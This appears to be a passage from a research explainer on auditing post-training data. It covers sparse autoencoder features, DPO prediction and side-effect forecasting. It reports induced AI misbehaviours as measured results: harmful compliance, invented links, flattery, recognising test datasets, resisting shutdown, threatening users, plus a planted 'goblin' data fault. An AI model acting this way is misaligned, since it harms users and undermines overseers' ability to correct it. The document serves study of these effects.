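One of their experiments shows why. They compared an ordinary model with a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice, using 1,000 real user prompts to find differences and 500 others to test them. The difference "gives shorter answers" had a frequency of 82.6% and an accuracy of 94.2%. "Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice" had a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 prompts, but an accuracy of 100%. A list sorted by combined score would put answer length far above the dangerous advice.

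### When models can read far more text

GPT-3 processed ten texts at a time, while current models can process thousands. *CorpusQA* (2026) describes models that accept millions of tokens in one prompt and tests them on collections of up to 10 million tokens. A large training dataset is still far longer. If the examples in Olmo 3's SFT dataset average 500 tokens, the dataset is about 1.1 billion tokens long, and a prompt of a million tokens would hold one example in a thousand.

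A larger sample doesn't guarantee better proposals either. Xu and colleagues built pairs of datasets from summaries of bills in the US Congress. Both datasets in a pair had the same broad topics, but within a topic such as health, one might cover mental health and the other the drug industry. The researchers showed a model 25, 50 or 100 summaries from each dataset and scored how well its proposals matched three such differences within social policy. With 100 summaries from each, the proposals scored 0.33 on F1 (where 1 is a perfect match) when social policy made up half of both datasets, and 0.09 when it made up only a fifth of one and most of the other. Labelling each summary by topic and telling the model to look within topics changed these scores to 0.41 and 0.08. Given samples of exactly the right summaries, the model scored about 0.7 in both cases.

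The model could evidently name the differences once it had the right texts to compare. In the harder case, a sample of 100 summaries from the first dataset would include only about seven on each social topic. Showing the model more summaries within this range, or switching from GPT-4.1 to the newer GPT-5.4, did not consistently improve the results. The test is somewhat harsh, because the model could propose only three differences and the imbalance between topics was a real and more obvious one. But an auditor faces the same problem when a dataset's most obvious features are harmless. Xu and colleagues did better by using features from a sparse autoencoder to select differences statistically before a language model described them.

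Because of these limits, recent systems spread the reading over many prompts. Kempf and colleagues have a model read each pair of answers separately and note the differences. The program embeds and clusters these notes, and a model summarises each cluster as one predicate. The program drops a cluster unless at least 65% of its notes attribute the behaviour to the same model. The model reads all the text, and a difference that appears in a few dozen pairs can form its own cluster. Jiang and colleagues used a similar procedure as a baseline for their own method. Kempf and colleagues found that differences proposed by language models held up on new prompts about as well as those proposed from sparse autoencoder features.

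*Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) still uses the original design, running a proposer on small samples and a ranker on the full data, on the grounds that comparing large image collections directly is infeasible. Its proposer is an open model with 30 billion parameters, so the paper provides little evidence about what the strongest models can do.

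Verification has become cheaper and more accurate. In *GPT as a measurement tool*, Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer compared GPT's labels with human labels on more than 1,000 tasks and found them generally indistinguishable. Asirvatham works at OpenAI, which makes GPT. Even if a model labels well on average, its labels still need to be checked by hand on both datasets.

### What these methods miss

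Rare differences are the hardest to find, because the proposer has to see a trait more than once to recognise a pattern. Suppose 1% of the answers in one dataset have a trait that the other lacks. A random sample of five answers will include at least two with the trait about one time in a thousand, and a sample of a hundred will about one time in four. Choosing samples with a classifier improves the odds if the classifier has learned the trait, but it may have learned formatting instead. Reading every answer removes the sampling problem, but the few notes about the trait can still end up in a larger cluster.

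Proposers are also more likely to list a trait with a common name, such as "formal", than one that takes a paragraph to describe. An alternative is to search numerically for a prompt that makes a model reproduce the data, but Zhong and colleagues expected such prompts to be hard to translate into words. Some differences can't be expressed as a predicate about a single text. For example, texts in one dataset may contradict each other more often than texts in the reference dataset do. *No More Free Lunch* (2026) points out that looking up a fact in 100 documents takes at most 100 checks, while finding every contradiction could take 4,950, one for each pair of documents.

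A reviewer can check the system in the same way as a two-sample test, by planting a known difference, such as an unrequested purchase in 3% of one dataset's answers, and seeing whether the system finds it. Verification can't reveal missed differences because it only tests predicates already proposed.

The verifier's errors affect validity, just as any other judge's errors affect a rate. They are worst for vague predicates. People from different backgrounds disagree about what is offensive, so "is offensive" may hold in one dataset for some readers and not for others. For concrete predicates, a simple program is often better. In 2022 the verifier was less reliable at detecting hyperlinks than a rule that searches for them. Kempf and colleagues used a search pattern to confirm that a new version of Gemini used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%.

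Finally, a verified difference between two datasets may not produce a difference between models trained on them, and its size is a poor guide to its effect. Murray and colleagues linked about 250 examples to Tulu 3's denials of true claims about inventions. A predicate describing those examples would have a validity below 0.0003 against a dataset that lacked them, so it would come last on any list sorted by validity.

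Comparing the trained models' answers avoids some of this guesswork, but it can only be done after training, and the results depend on the prompts. Kempf and colleagues also examined a model fine-tuned to assume its user was female. Neither of the methods they tried found this assumption in the model's answers to the 1,000 ordinary prompts, though they did find that the answers had become shorter and less detailed. When the researchers checked the answers, they found that few of the prompts gave the model a chance to show the assumption, and that it seldom did so even on those prompts.

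## Can features read from inside a model show what a dataset will teach?

A language model asked to compare datasets can report only the differences it detects and can put into words. Researchers can instead record the numbers a model computes as it processes two datasets, look for patterns that are more common in one, and describe those patterns afterwards. The model computes thousands of these numbers for every token, and they partly encode the text's subject, style and purpose. If developers are about to train that same model, the patterns may give some indication of what it will learn.

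### What a sparse autoencoder does

The numbers that a model computes for one token at one layer form a list called an activation. In Llama 3.3 70B, an activation has 8,192 entries. Concepts seem to correspond to directions, which are particular mixtures of all the entries, while single entries rarely correspond to anything a person could name. Models appear to use many more concepts than an activation has entries, so the directions overlap.

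A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to separate these mixtures. It converts an activation x into a much longer list a, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The function σ sets most entries to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to make the error ‖x − x̂‖² small while keeping the vector a sparse, either by penalising non-zero entries or by limiting their number.

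Each entry of a is a feature with its own direction, a column of W_dec. The rebuilt activation is a sum of these directions, weighted by how active each feature is. Since the SAE can use only a hundred or so features per token, it rebuilds activations best if each feature stands for something that recurs in text, such as an apology, a legal citation or a bulleted list. Nobody chooses these concepts in advance, so they may include some that a reviewer would not have thought to count.

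Features come without names. To label one, researchers typically show a language model ten passages where the feature is active and ten where it is not. The label is the model's guess, based on those twenty passages, about what distinguishes the two sets.

### Comparing datasets by their features

In December 2025, Jiang and colleagues turned this into a method for comparing datasets. They used Llama 3.3 70B as the reader model, with a 65,536-feature SAE from Goodfire, a company that develops tools for interpreting models. The reader doesn't have to be the model that generated the texts or one that will be trained on them.

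1. The reader processes a text, and the SAE converts the activation of every token into features.
2. For each feature, the program keeps the highest value it reaches on any token.
3. A text counts as having the feature if that value is above zero.
4. The program subtracts the feature's frequency in the reference dataset from its frequency in the audited one.
5. A language model relabels the 200 features with the largest differences and condenses them into at most ten statements, which a judge model checks against the texts.

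The fourth step calculates the same quantity as the validity of a predicate, but uses a feature instead of a judge model to label the texts. A single reading of a text labels it for all 65,536 features, whereas a judge model would need a separate question for each.

To test the method on known differences, the researchers had a model rewrite 500 chat answers in 13 tones, and separately sorted film descriptions by genre. GPT-5 then scored how well the five features that differed most matched the true tone or genre, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for neither. The averages were 0.80 for tones and 0.75 for genres. One of the top features for the casual tone, "casual/cool slang and informal speech patterns", matched it exactly. One for an imaginative tone was about groups gathering to share stories, and scored 0. When GPT-5 was instead shown the two sets of texts and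 asked for the main difference, its answers scored 0.78 for tones and 0.90 for genres, so the features offered no clear advantage when the differences were this obvious.

Features did better when the task was to find what distinguished one model's answers from those of nine others. On average, the statements based on features described larger differences than statements from two pipelines in which a language model compared the answers, and a judge confirmed more of the feature-based statements. For example, only the features showed that GPT-OSS-120B's answers often contained malformed characters, at a rate 35 points above that of any other model. In comparisons of two sets of answers, which are closer to an ordinary audit, the ten feature-based statements together covered about as many answers as the language models' statements, or slightly fewer.

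The SAE method often processes fewer tokens than language-model pipelines. Jiang and colleagues report a two- to eightfold reduction. The reduction was largest in the comparisons among ten models, where the SAE method used 3.5 million tokens and the pipelines used 25 to 28 million, because a program can store each text's features and reuse them. For comparisons of two sets of answers, the pipelines used 1.8 to 2.4 times as many tokens as the SAE method. An auditor comparing one dataset with one reference should expect the SAE method to use about half as many tokens.

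### Features that occur together

Features can also show which traits go together within a dataset. Suppose P(i) and P(j) are the shares of texts with features i and j, and P(i,j) is the share with both. Normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) compares P(i,j) with the share that chance would produce:

NPMI = log[ P(i,j) / (P(i)P(j)) ] / −log P(i,j)

The normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) of two features is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they only ever occur together. In a set of 1,000 texts, if one feature appears in 15, another in 12, and both in 10, the NPMI is log(0.01/0.00018)/−log 0.01, or 0.87.

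The 65,536 features form about two billion pairs. Most pairs that often occur together are obvious, such as "dog" with "pet", so Jiang and colleagues looked for ones whose labels had little to do with each other.

To test this, the researchers added ten texts with an unusual combination of traits, such as Croatian texts full of emojis or explanations of baseball rules in slang, to 990 ordinary ones. The pairs of features that the method picked out included the planted combinations, such as a Croatian feature with an emoji feature. This is a little easier than finding the ten texts without a clue, because the researchers used keywords to recognise the relevant pairs, and a reviewer who didn't know the answer would have had to read the whole list. A language model that read the same texts found the combinations only in some runs, depending on the order of the texts. In a larger test with 10,000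 texts, of which 0.2% were planted, the language model missed three of the four planted links in every batch.

The most useful result for auditors came from 10,000 examples of Tulu 3's SFT data. Features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX in the prompts tended to occur with a feature for hope in the answers, because many answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". A language model that read the same examples in batches did not propose this link. Murray and colleagues later traced the phrase back from the trained model's behaviour, but Jiang and colleagues started with the data. They listed five prompt features that accompanied the phrase, had new prompts written with and without them, and gave these to Tulu 3. The model used the phrase mainly when a problem had several parts and a story character, sometimes even when the problem was about coding. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which comes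 from the same base model, never used it.

In this case, the data revealed a learned habit before anyone had seen it. But the researchers followed up only one link this way, so the result doesn't show how often a strong link in the data becomes a habit in the model.

### Sorting texts by something other than topic

Features can also help a reviewer find personas that clustering by topic would hide, because the reviewer can discard features unrelated to the trait of interest before clustering. Jiang and colleagues kept only the features whose labels resembled a chosen phrase. They then clustered the texts by similarity, measured as the number of features two texts shared divided by the number found in either.

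This method grouped 960 synthetic news paragraphs by topic, sentiment, writing style or time frame, depending on which the researchers asked for, while ordinary embeddings kept grouping them by topic. Ordinary embeddings sorted 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems into clusters about money, time and counting objects. The features related to step-by-step reasoning instead produced one cluster of solutions organised by words such as "first" and "then", another of solutions that used "so" and "since", and a third of solutions that went straight to the calculation.

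The feature-based clusters were only moderately distinct. A language model used only the cluster descriptions to match each solution to a cluster. It chose correctly for 55–75% of solutions in the feature-based clusters, compared with 42–98% in clusters from ordinary embeddings. For film descriptions sorted into five clusters by how they presented the characters, accuracy fell to 17% for one cluster, which is no better than guessing.

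### Where features mislead

A feature's label can be close to the trait of interest and still describe something else. When Jiang and colleagues searched for brief answers, the closest feature's label, "instructions requesting brief or concise responses", described requests for brevity. Searching with that feature found fewer brief answers than searching with ordinary embeddings. Also, only 61,521 of the 65,536 features had labels. The researchers suggest that this is because Goodfire had removed many harmful features, which are the ones someone auditing for dangerous content would want.

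A feature with an accurate label can still give an inaccurate count. In SAEs, a general feature can fail to activate on text that a more specific feature covers, a problem called feature absorption. If a feature for warnings doesn't activate on drug warnings because another feature covers those, the count of warnings will be too low, and the error will be larger in a dataset with more medical answers.

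Jiang and colleagues analysed only texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the limit of the tool they used, but reasoning examples in post-training data can be much longer. Taking a feature's maximum activation over all tokens favours long texts, because they give the feature more chances to activate by accident, so a reviewer should compare answers of similar length.

Results also depend on the reader model and its SAE. With Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller reader, the methods recovered known differences less well. An SAE with about 16,000 features found none of the planted combinations, probably because it often lacked the necessary features. For example, none of its feature labels contained "Croatian" or "Slavic".

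Researchers also disagree more broadly about whether SAEs are worth the effort. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple baselines outperform them at steering a model's output towards a given concept. In that task, the researcher already knows the concept and can build a detector for it directly. The best argument for SAEs in auditing is that they can suggest concepts nobody has thought of, as with the "hope" in Tulu 3's data. For a trait the reviewer can already name, a judge model with a tested rubric is usually better.

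### From preference pairs to predictions

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested whether features in a preference dataset predict what a model learns from it. Their main dataset was Dolci, the public post-training data for Olmo 3, which includes roughly 260,000 preference pairs. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's SFT examples, trained an SAE on the resulting model, and ran the chosen and rejected answers through the model and the SAE. The features therefore came from the same model that they would later train with DPO.

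The researchers work at Goodfire, which is building the method into Silico, its commercial platform for developing models. The company benefits if the method looks good, but the paper gives enough detail to check the main claims.

SAEs often split one behaviour among many narrow features, such as bold type in web pages and bold type in formulas. Bhalla and colleagues therefore grouped features that tend to be active in the same texts, which gave 814 clusters. For each preference pair and each cluster, they computed

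u = (features active only in the chosen answer − features active only in the rejected answer) / (features in the cluster)

counting a feature as active if it appeared on more than 1% of the answer's tokens. In a cluster of ten features related to refusing, if one is active only in the chosen answer and six only in the rejected answer, then u is −0.5. A negative average over many pairs suggests that DPO will make the model refuse less.

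To find where in the dataset a lean came from, they sorted the pairs into 512 groups by the combined features of both answers, ignoring which one was chosen. Sorting by the difference between the answers would have made every group lean one way by construction. They then compared each group's average u with the average elsewhere, and kept the leans that had the same direction in two halves of the data.

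Comparing each group with the rest removes any difference between chosen and rejected answers that the whole dataset shares. For example, if chosen answers are longer across the dataset, more features will be active in them across the dataset. Removing this shared difference helps isolate unusual groups, but DPO still learns from it, so a reviewer should also check the overall averages.

A second version of the method clusters the features of prompts, such as those typical of physics questions, and tests whether the difference between chosen and rejected answers is unusual for prompts of that kind. This version can distinguish data that rewards refusing dangerous requests from data that rewards refusing harmless ones.

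Movva, Milli and colleagues had already used SAEs to describe preference data in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), independently of Goodfire. They found that people voting on chatbot answers in an online arena tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. Bhalla and colleagues say their own contribution is to check such descriptions against a full-scale training run.

### What the R² of 0.9 measures

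Bhalla and colleagues used the difference between chosen and rejected answers to predict how each cluster of features would change. They then had the model answer prompts from Dolci before and after DPO, ran its answers through the SAE, and measured how much each cluster had changed. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in these changes between clusters (R² = 0.9). When they made separate predictions for different kinds of prompt, R² was 0.58.

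Goodfire's announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging*, mentions only the higher figure and presents it as evidence that the method predicts "which behaviors DPO will amplify or suppress". That reading is generous, because the comparison is between activity levels of feature clusters, which differ from behaviours that a user would recognise. The same SAE produced both sides of the comparison, so anything it fails to represent is missing from both. On Dolci's preference pairs, it captured 83% of the variation in the model's activations.

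The test prompts also came from Dolci, and DPO rewards the features of the chosen answers on such prompts, so some agreement is expected. The result is little evidence of how well the features predict side effects on unrelated subjects. It would be useful to compare the forecast with a simpler one, such as one based on word counts or a judge's labels. If the simpler forecast also reached 0.9, the features would have added nothing to the prediction.

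Finally, the correlations come from one model and one dataset. An R² of 0.9 is still a strong result for a forecast made without any DPO training, and much stronger than any result available for most commonly used statistics. But the lower figure is the relevant one for problems that arise only with certain prompts. Bhalla and colleagues suggest it is lower because many prompt clusters cover only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

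### What turned up in Dolci

The first problem was that in some of Dolci's pairs, the chosen answer complied with a dangerous request and the rejected answer refused. Many of the requests used a fictional setting as an excuse, such as a world without ethics in which the user needs help finding a drug dealer. After DPO on Dolci, the rate of harmful answers on a set of safety tests rose from 15.7% to 21.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 12.0% to 13.2% for Olmo 3 7B, and from 9.0% to 14.3% for a 32B Olmo model. It also rose from 7.4% to 19.7% for Tulu 3 70B, which has its own preference data.

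Compliance with harmless requests also rose, from 89% to 99% for the Llama model, so DPO had made the models more compliant in general. Using a judge to count refusals separately in the chosen and rejected answers would probably have given the same warning.

A reviewer would have been less likely to think of counting the other problems. One group of prompts asked for resources on sensitive topics, such as the stigma of unemployment, and the chosen answers tended to include web links. On 100 test prompts of this kind, the number of links that didn't work rose from 37 before DPO to 412 after it. Bhalla and colleagues call these links hallucinated, and Goodfire says manual inspection found that the model's links were almost always invented. The automatic count is cruder, since a real page can be offline or reject automated requests. The total number of links also rose sharply, so the count doesn't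 show that any given link became less reliable.

Another group contained physics questions. When a puzzled user asked about the double-slit experiment, the chosen answer began by praising the questions and the user's deep thinking, while the rejected answer went almost straight to the explanation. The researchers then wrote 100 prompts of pseudo-profound physics with meaningless equations and had GPT-5.5 rate, from 1 to 7, how much each answer praised the question. The average rating rose from 1.32 before DPO to 2.18 after.

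That is still fairly mild flattery, but it barely changed the model's overall score across 15 of the usual tests for sycophancy. An average over many subjects is unlikely to show an increase confined to one of them.

The flattering answers may not reflect anyone's preference. In many of Olmo 3's pairs, the chosen answer is the one from the larger of two models. If the larger model flatters people who ask about physics and the smaller one doesn't, DPO will teach flattery even though no person or judge selected it.

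The method also found pairs that taught the model to recognise well-known test datasets, and others involving a genre of fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. In the fan fiction pairs, the chosen answers contained the scene and the rejected ones were refusals. A reviewer would be unlikely to include this genre on a list of traits to check.

Finding a suspicious group of pairs doesn't prove that it caused the behaviour. For four of the five problems, Bhalla and colleagues repeated DPO on the Llama model without the suspected pairs:

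| Behaviour | Before DPO | After DPO | After DPO without the suspected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% |
| Links that don't work, 100 prompts | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Test datasets correctly identified | 8% | 25% | 28% |
| Fan-fiction score | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| Praise for physics questions (1–7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | not tried |

Removing the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer refused much more clearly than the chosen one brought the rate of harmful answers back to its starting point, which is good evidence that those pairs had caused the increase. In the other three cases, removing the suspected pairs made little or no difference. For example, after the researchers deleted 9,732 pairs whose chosen answers contained links, the model produced nearly as many broken links as before.

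The features correctly indicated that these three narrow behaviours would increase, but most of the increase must have come from pairs outside the suspected groups. For these behaviours, the paper's results therefore don't support Goodfire's claim that its predictions can be traced back to the data responsible for each behaviour. In the fan-fiction case, the researchers found a much larger group of similar stories in the SFT data. They suggest that DPO may have strengthened a tendency the model already had, perhaps through pairs that rewarded fan fiction in general.

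Bhalla and colleagues also selected these cases, which they describe as some of the most interesting and egregious. They do not say how many equally strong predictions failed when tested, so the R² of 0.58 is better evidence of how reliable such predictions are.

### The planted goblins

Bhalla and colleagues also planted a fault in the data. They rewrote about 5% of Dolci's SFT answers (87,000) to use the word "goblin" repeatedly, and replaced about 5% of the preference pairs (13,680) with new pairs in which only the chosen answer did so. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half its answers on a set of standard tests.

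The experiment in the paper tested only whether the method can fix a known fault, although Goodfire presents it as proof that the method can also find one. The researchers already knew to look for goblins. They made separate pairs of answers with and without goblins, used them to compute the direction in the model's activations that represents goblins, and showed that several training techniques could use this direction to suppress the trait. A test of discovery would give the altered dataset to someone who had not been told what was changed. It would preferably also use a subtler trait, because "goblin" would be at or near the top of a list of the words that distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones.

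### Why preference pairs may be easier to predict from

The main correlations in *Anatomy of Post-Training* concern DPO. There are reasons to expect lower ones for SFT.

Both answers in a preference pair respond to the same prompt, so subtracting the rejected answer's features from the chosen answer's largely cancels out whatever the prompt contributes to both, such as its subject. The remaining difference is close to what DPO rewards. An SFT example has only one answer, and most of that answer's features would have appeared in the model's own answer anyway.

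The simplified policy dataset shows the difference more exactly. Suppose a share p of the answers favour regulation, the model currently favours it with probability q, and it has no other cue. The slope of the SFT loss with respect to the model's log-odds is then

q − p

so SFT moves the model only as far as the data differs from what it already does. If 62% of the answers favour regulation, a model that starts at 40% will move towards regulation, one that starts at 62% will not move, and one that starts at 80% will move away from it. The dataset supplies p but not q. With DPO, the ideal shift in log-odds depends only on β and on how the pairs split, not on where the model starts, so an auditor can read the direction from the data alone.

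DPO also tends to strengthen or weaken behaviours the model already has. Bhalla and colleagues say that it can hardly teach a behaviour the model almost never shows beforehand without damaging other abilities, so they planted goblins in the SFT data as well. An SAE trained on the model just before DPO is likely to have features for much of what DPO can change. SFT can introduce phrases, facts and formats that were rare or absent before, and an SAE trained before SFT may have no features for them.

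SFT data has no rejected answers to compare against, but an auditor could have the model answer the SFT prompts before training and use those answers as the rejected ones. This requires generating a lot of text, but no training run. Comparing different kinds of prompt within the SFT data can also help. The "I hope it is correct" habit was visible because the phrase appeared in answers to some kinds of prompt and not others.

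It is still unclear how well either approach predicts the effects of SFT. Bhalla and colleagues built a version of their method for unpaired data and used it to find the extra fan fiction, but they do not report a correlation between its predictions and what a model learned. Goodfire lists SFT among the kinds of training it hopes to cover next.

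## How well do people and models predict a dataset's effects by reading it?

Forecasts based on features require access to a model's activations. A reviewer with only the text can guess what a model will learn from it, but such guesses can be badly wrong. When researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure code, it began giving dangerous advice on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. Before publishing, they asked other researchers to rate how surprising they would find each of a long list of possible results, according to a post by team member Owain Evans quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025). Evans later told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that the respondents did not expect the actual result. This was a small survey about one result, so it can't show how often readers are wrong.

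Ye and colleagues released 6,575 datasets of about 150 prompts and answers each, all with a measured side effect. The effects cover eight behaviours: encouraging self-harm, endorsing drunk driving, threatening the user, resisting shutdown, speaking as if from the nineteenth century, becoming distressed under criticism, favouring academic careers, and siding with a superior civilisation against humanity. One dataset contains ordinary answers to everyday questions, yet a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

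### Scoring the datasets

To measure a side effect, which they call elicitation, the researchers trained Qwen3 1.7B, a small open model, on each dataset. They then gave it 75 to 96 test prompts for the target behaviour, most of which don't mention it. For drunk driving, for example, most prompts ask about things like enjoying a commute or planning a night out. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the average is the elicitation score. A dataset counts as having the effect if its score is above the 95% interval around the untrained model's score and at least three answers score above zero.

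Naturalness measures how much a dataset looks like real post-training data. A judge compared pairs of datasets with the same target behaviour and decided which looked more realistic, and each dataset took part in 16 comparisons. The researchers converted the verdicts into ratings with a Bradley–Terry model, in which each dataset has a strength s and

probability that A beats B = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

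The rating is 1500 + 400 log₁₀ s, so a dataset rated 400 points above another should win ten comparisons for each one it loses. Single verdicts were noisy. Among pairs on which the judge gave a clear verdict in both orders, swapping the order changed its preference 42% of the time. The ratings were much steadier because each combines many verdicts.

The researchers measured surprisingness by how badly other models, called auditors, predicted the effect. In the multiple-choice version, three auditors each read the whole dataset and picked one of the eight behaviours. Surprisingness is the share of auditors that picked wrongly. In the open-ended version, one auditor listed up to four likely side effects without seeing any options. A judge scored how well each guess matched the real effect, and surprisingness is one minus the best score.

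### What the auditors missed

All three multiple-choice auditors missed the target behaviour for 20% of the datasets. Independent random guesses would all have missed it (7/8)³, or 67%, of the time, so the auditors did learn something from the data. The open-ended auditor's guesses included a full match for 19% of the datasets and no match at all for another 19%. These figures don't show how often ordinary data would surprise an auditor, because the researchers were looking for datasets with surprising effects.

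The multiple-choice auditors also had an advantage over a real reviewer, because they were told that every dataset had one of the eight effects. The researchers left out a "none of the above" option because models chose it too often in an early trial. Without this information, the auditors might often have predicted no effect.

Larger auditors were not reliably more accurate. The three auditors were versions of GPT-5.6 with different prices, and the researchers used price as a rough guide to size. The most expensive version was the most accurate on groups of datasets that make up about half the collection, but cheaper versions did better on nearly all the rest.

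Some of the misses were correct predictions of a different effect. The researchers checked this on 540 datasets from a later release of the collection, which covers 18 behaviours. Among the datasets that showed their target effect again after retraining, 96% also induced at least one other behaviour, and they induced four others on average. Across the whole sample, all three auditors missed the target in 44% of cases, which fell to 28% when any induced behaviour counted as correct.

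### Researchers compared with a model

The same complication affects the study's comparison with people. Twenty-five machine learning researchers, mostly at PhD level, each read eight datasets, plus a ninth that openly showed one of the behaviours as an attention check. Four failed the check, and the other 21 made 168 predictions about 64 datasets, choosing from the same eight behaviours.

After the study, Ye and colleagues found that each of the 64 datasets induced at least one behaviour besides its target. They trained the small model on each dataset twice more and counted any behaviour that appeared both times as a correct answer, along with the target. For a typical dataset, this made about four of the eight options correct, so a random guess was right about half the time. The table shows this scoring next to the stricter one, which accepts only the target. The second row is calculated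 from the published counts.

| Who or what predicted | Any induced behaviour | Target only |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 50% | 12.5% |
| "Resists shutdown" every time | 67% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The researchers beat chance by about 13 points under the first scoring and 8 points under the second. Each margin has a 95% interval about 14 points wide, so they probably did better than guessing, but perhaps only slightly.

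They would have done at least as well on the first scoring by answering "resists shutdown" for every dataset without reading any, because 43 of the 64 datasets induced that behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol relied heavily on this answer. It missed the target in 82 of its 192 predictions, and in 64 of those 82 it chose resisting shutdown. Of those 64 answers, 44 (69%) counted as correct, which is about what the behaviour's frequency alone would produce, so they are little evidence that the model had understood the particular dataset.

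The 57% on the stricter scoring is much better evidence, because always giving the same answer would be right for at most an eighth of the datasets. But it isn't an estimate of the model's accuracy on the whole collection, because the researchers chose equal numbers of datasets that none, one, two or all three of the auditors got right, which fixed the auditors' average accuracy on these 64 datasets at 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of those auditors, though the 57% comes from new trials in which it reasoned for longer.

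The human participants also read less than the model, which received every example. They initially saw ten examples, opened more in only 35% of trials, and spent a median of 2.6 minutes per dataset. A reviewer who spent an afternoon on one dataset might do better.

People and models tended to find the same datasets difficult. Participants scored 24 points above chance on datasets that all three auditors got right, but only 5 points above on those that all three missed. Participants also did worse on natural-looking data, scoring 7 points above chance on the most natural third and 22 points above on the least natural third. This supports using models' failures as a measure of surprise, since those failures don't seem to be specific to one family of auditors.

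### Whether the effects carry over and recur

A dataset's effect can be predicted from the data alone only if it is similar across models. Ye and colleagues therefore trained five other models, two Llama models and three larger versions of Qwen3, on the same datasets. These models had 1 to 14 billion parameters. In 72% of cases, a dataset raised the target behaviour above the normal range in all five. More than 90% of datasets raised it in each Llama model, and 82% did so in the largest Qwen3 model.

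These results suggest that much of the effect is a property of the data, so trying to predict it from the data alone is reasonable. But some of the agreement may come from fine-tuning in general. The researchers found that even ordinary post-training data pushed some behaviours above the untrained model's normal range. They think resisting shutdown is so common because the untrained model often answers questions about shutdown with disclaimers or stock refusals, and fine-tuning on their datasets makes it more willing to engage.

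To address this, the later release requires a dataset's score to be at least three standard deviations above the average score of 40 models trained on random samples of 150 examples from Tulu 3's data. The transfer test used the earlier, looser rule.

The effects that most surprised the auditors transferred to other models less often. When all three auditors had predicted an effect, it appeared in all five models 84% of the time, compared with 53% when none had. Some of the unpredicted effects may depend on details of the original model that auditors can't see by reading the data. Others may have been flukes, where a dataset passed the threshold by luck and had no real effect to predict or to reproduce in another model.

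Some effects disappear when the original model is retrained on the same data, so even a perfect reader could not reliably predict them. When the researchers repeated the training, 75% of the 540 datasets in the later sample again exceeded the untrained model's range, and 66% again passed the stricter rule.

Many of the effects are also small. One dataset contains ordinary advice, such as how to thicken a sauce or fix a printer. It counts as encouraging self-harm because 5 of the trained model's 80 answers scored above zero, for an average of 0.044. Any such answer would be serious in a released product, but an effect of this size is hard to measure with 80 prompts.

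Ye and colleagues also warn that their datasets are synthetic and far smaller than those used in production, and that they tested only single replies, not longer conversations. A side effect that appears after training on 150 examples might vanish if those examples were mixed into two million others. The study therefore can't show how well people or models would predict the effects of a full post-training dataset.

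### Predicting whether anything will go wrong

In practice, a reviewer doesn't know in advance whether a dataset has a side effect. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) tested the harder question of whether training on a dataset would noticeably increase a given failure, such as deception or sycophancy. Its benchmark combines 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. Some datasets contain 1,000 answers with one flaw in one field, such as flattery in business advice. Others contain accurate answers, or real post-training data with and without flawed examples added.

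To measure each failure, they gave the model 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned option, and sampled 20 answers to each question. A failure counted as emerging if the model chose the misaligned option significantly more often after training and the increase was larger than the model's usual drift after training on harmless factual answers. The second condition guards against mistaking general effects of fine-tuning for the failure, much like the stricter rule in the later release of surprising datasets.

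Chen and colleagues tested forecasters on 426 cases, all involving held-out datasets and relatively strong held-out models. The failure emerged in 22% of the cases. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case where the failure emerged than to a random case where it did not. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
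| The model forecasting its own training | 0.448 |
| Frontier models with a prompt | 0.48–0.65 |
| Open model fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.682 |
| How often each failure emerged in the past | 0.713 |
| Frontier models shown results from weaker models | 0.72–0.76 |
| Decomposed forecaster | 0.801 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that scored 86% in the comparison with people, was right only 48.8% of the time on a version of this test with equal numbers of positive and negative cases. The two studies use different datasets and measures, so their results aren't directly comparable. But picking a likely effect from a list is easier when you know an effect exists, and a reviewer usually needs to find out whether there is one.

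The decomposed forecaster splits the problem into parts. One model searches the dataset, reads 100 to 200 examples and writes a short report on any harmful patterns. Another model uses the report to score how consistently the data pushes towards each failure. A logistic regression then combines four numbers, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

probability = σ(−1.97 + 0.96α + 2.40B − 0.50γ − 0.19b)

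Here α is how often the failure emerged in earlier training runs, γ is the dataset's score for that failure, B is its highest score for any failure, and b is how often the model chose the misaligned option before training. B gets the most weight because datasets that induced one failure usually induced several. The negative weight on γ has no practical meaning, because γ and B are almost perfectly correlated, and removing γ did not change the results.

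Predicting each failure from its past frequency alone did better than any frontier model with only a prompt, much as always answering "resists shutdown" did better than the researchers. But this method can't help anyone choose between datasets, because it gives every dataset the same probability of a given failure, so its AUROC within that failure is exactly 0.5. Using α and b without reading the data gave an overall AUROC of 0.736, and adding the scores from the data raised it by about 0.07. Within a single failure, the gain was larger, from 0.70 to about 0.80.

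Within a given dataset, reading the data did not help predict which failures would emerge or in which models. Chen and colleagues therefore describe their system as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is, with a weak correction for the model. It could help a reviewer decide which datasets to test first, but it is less suited to predicting what a particular model will do.

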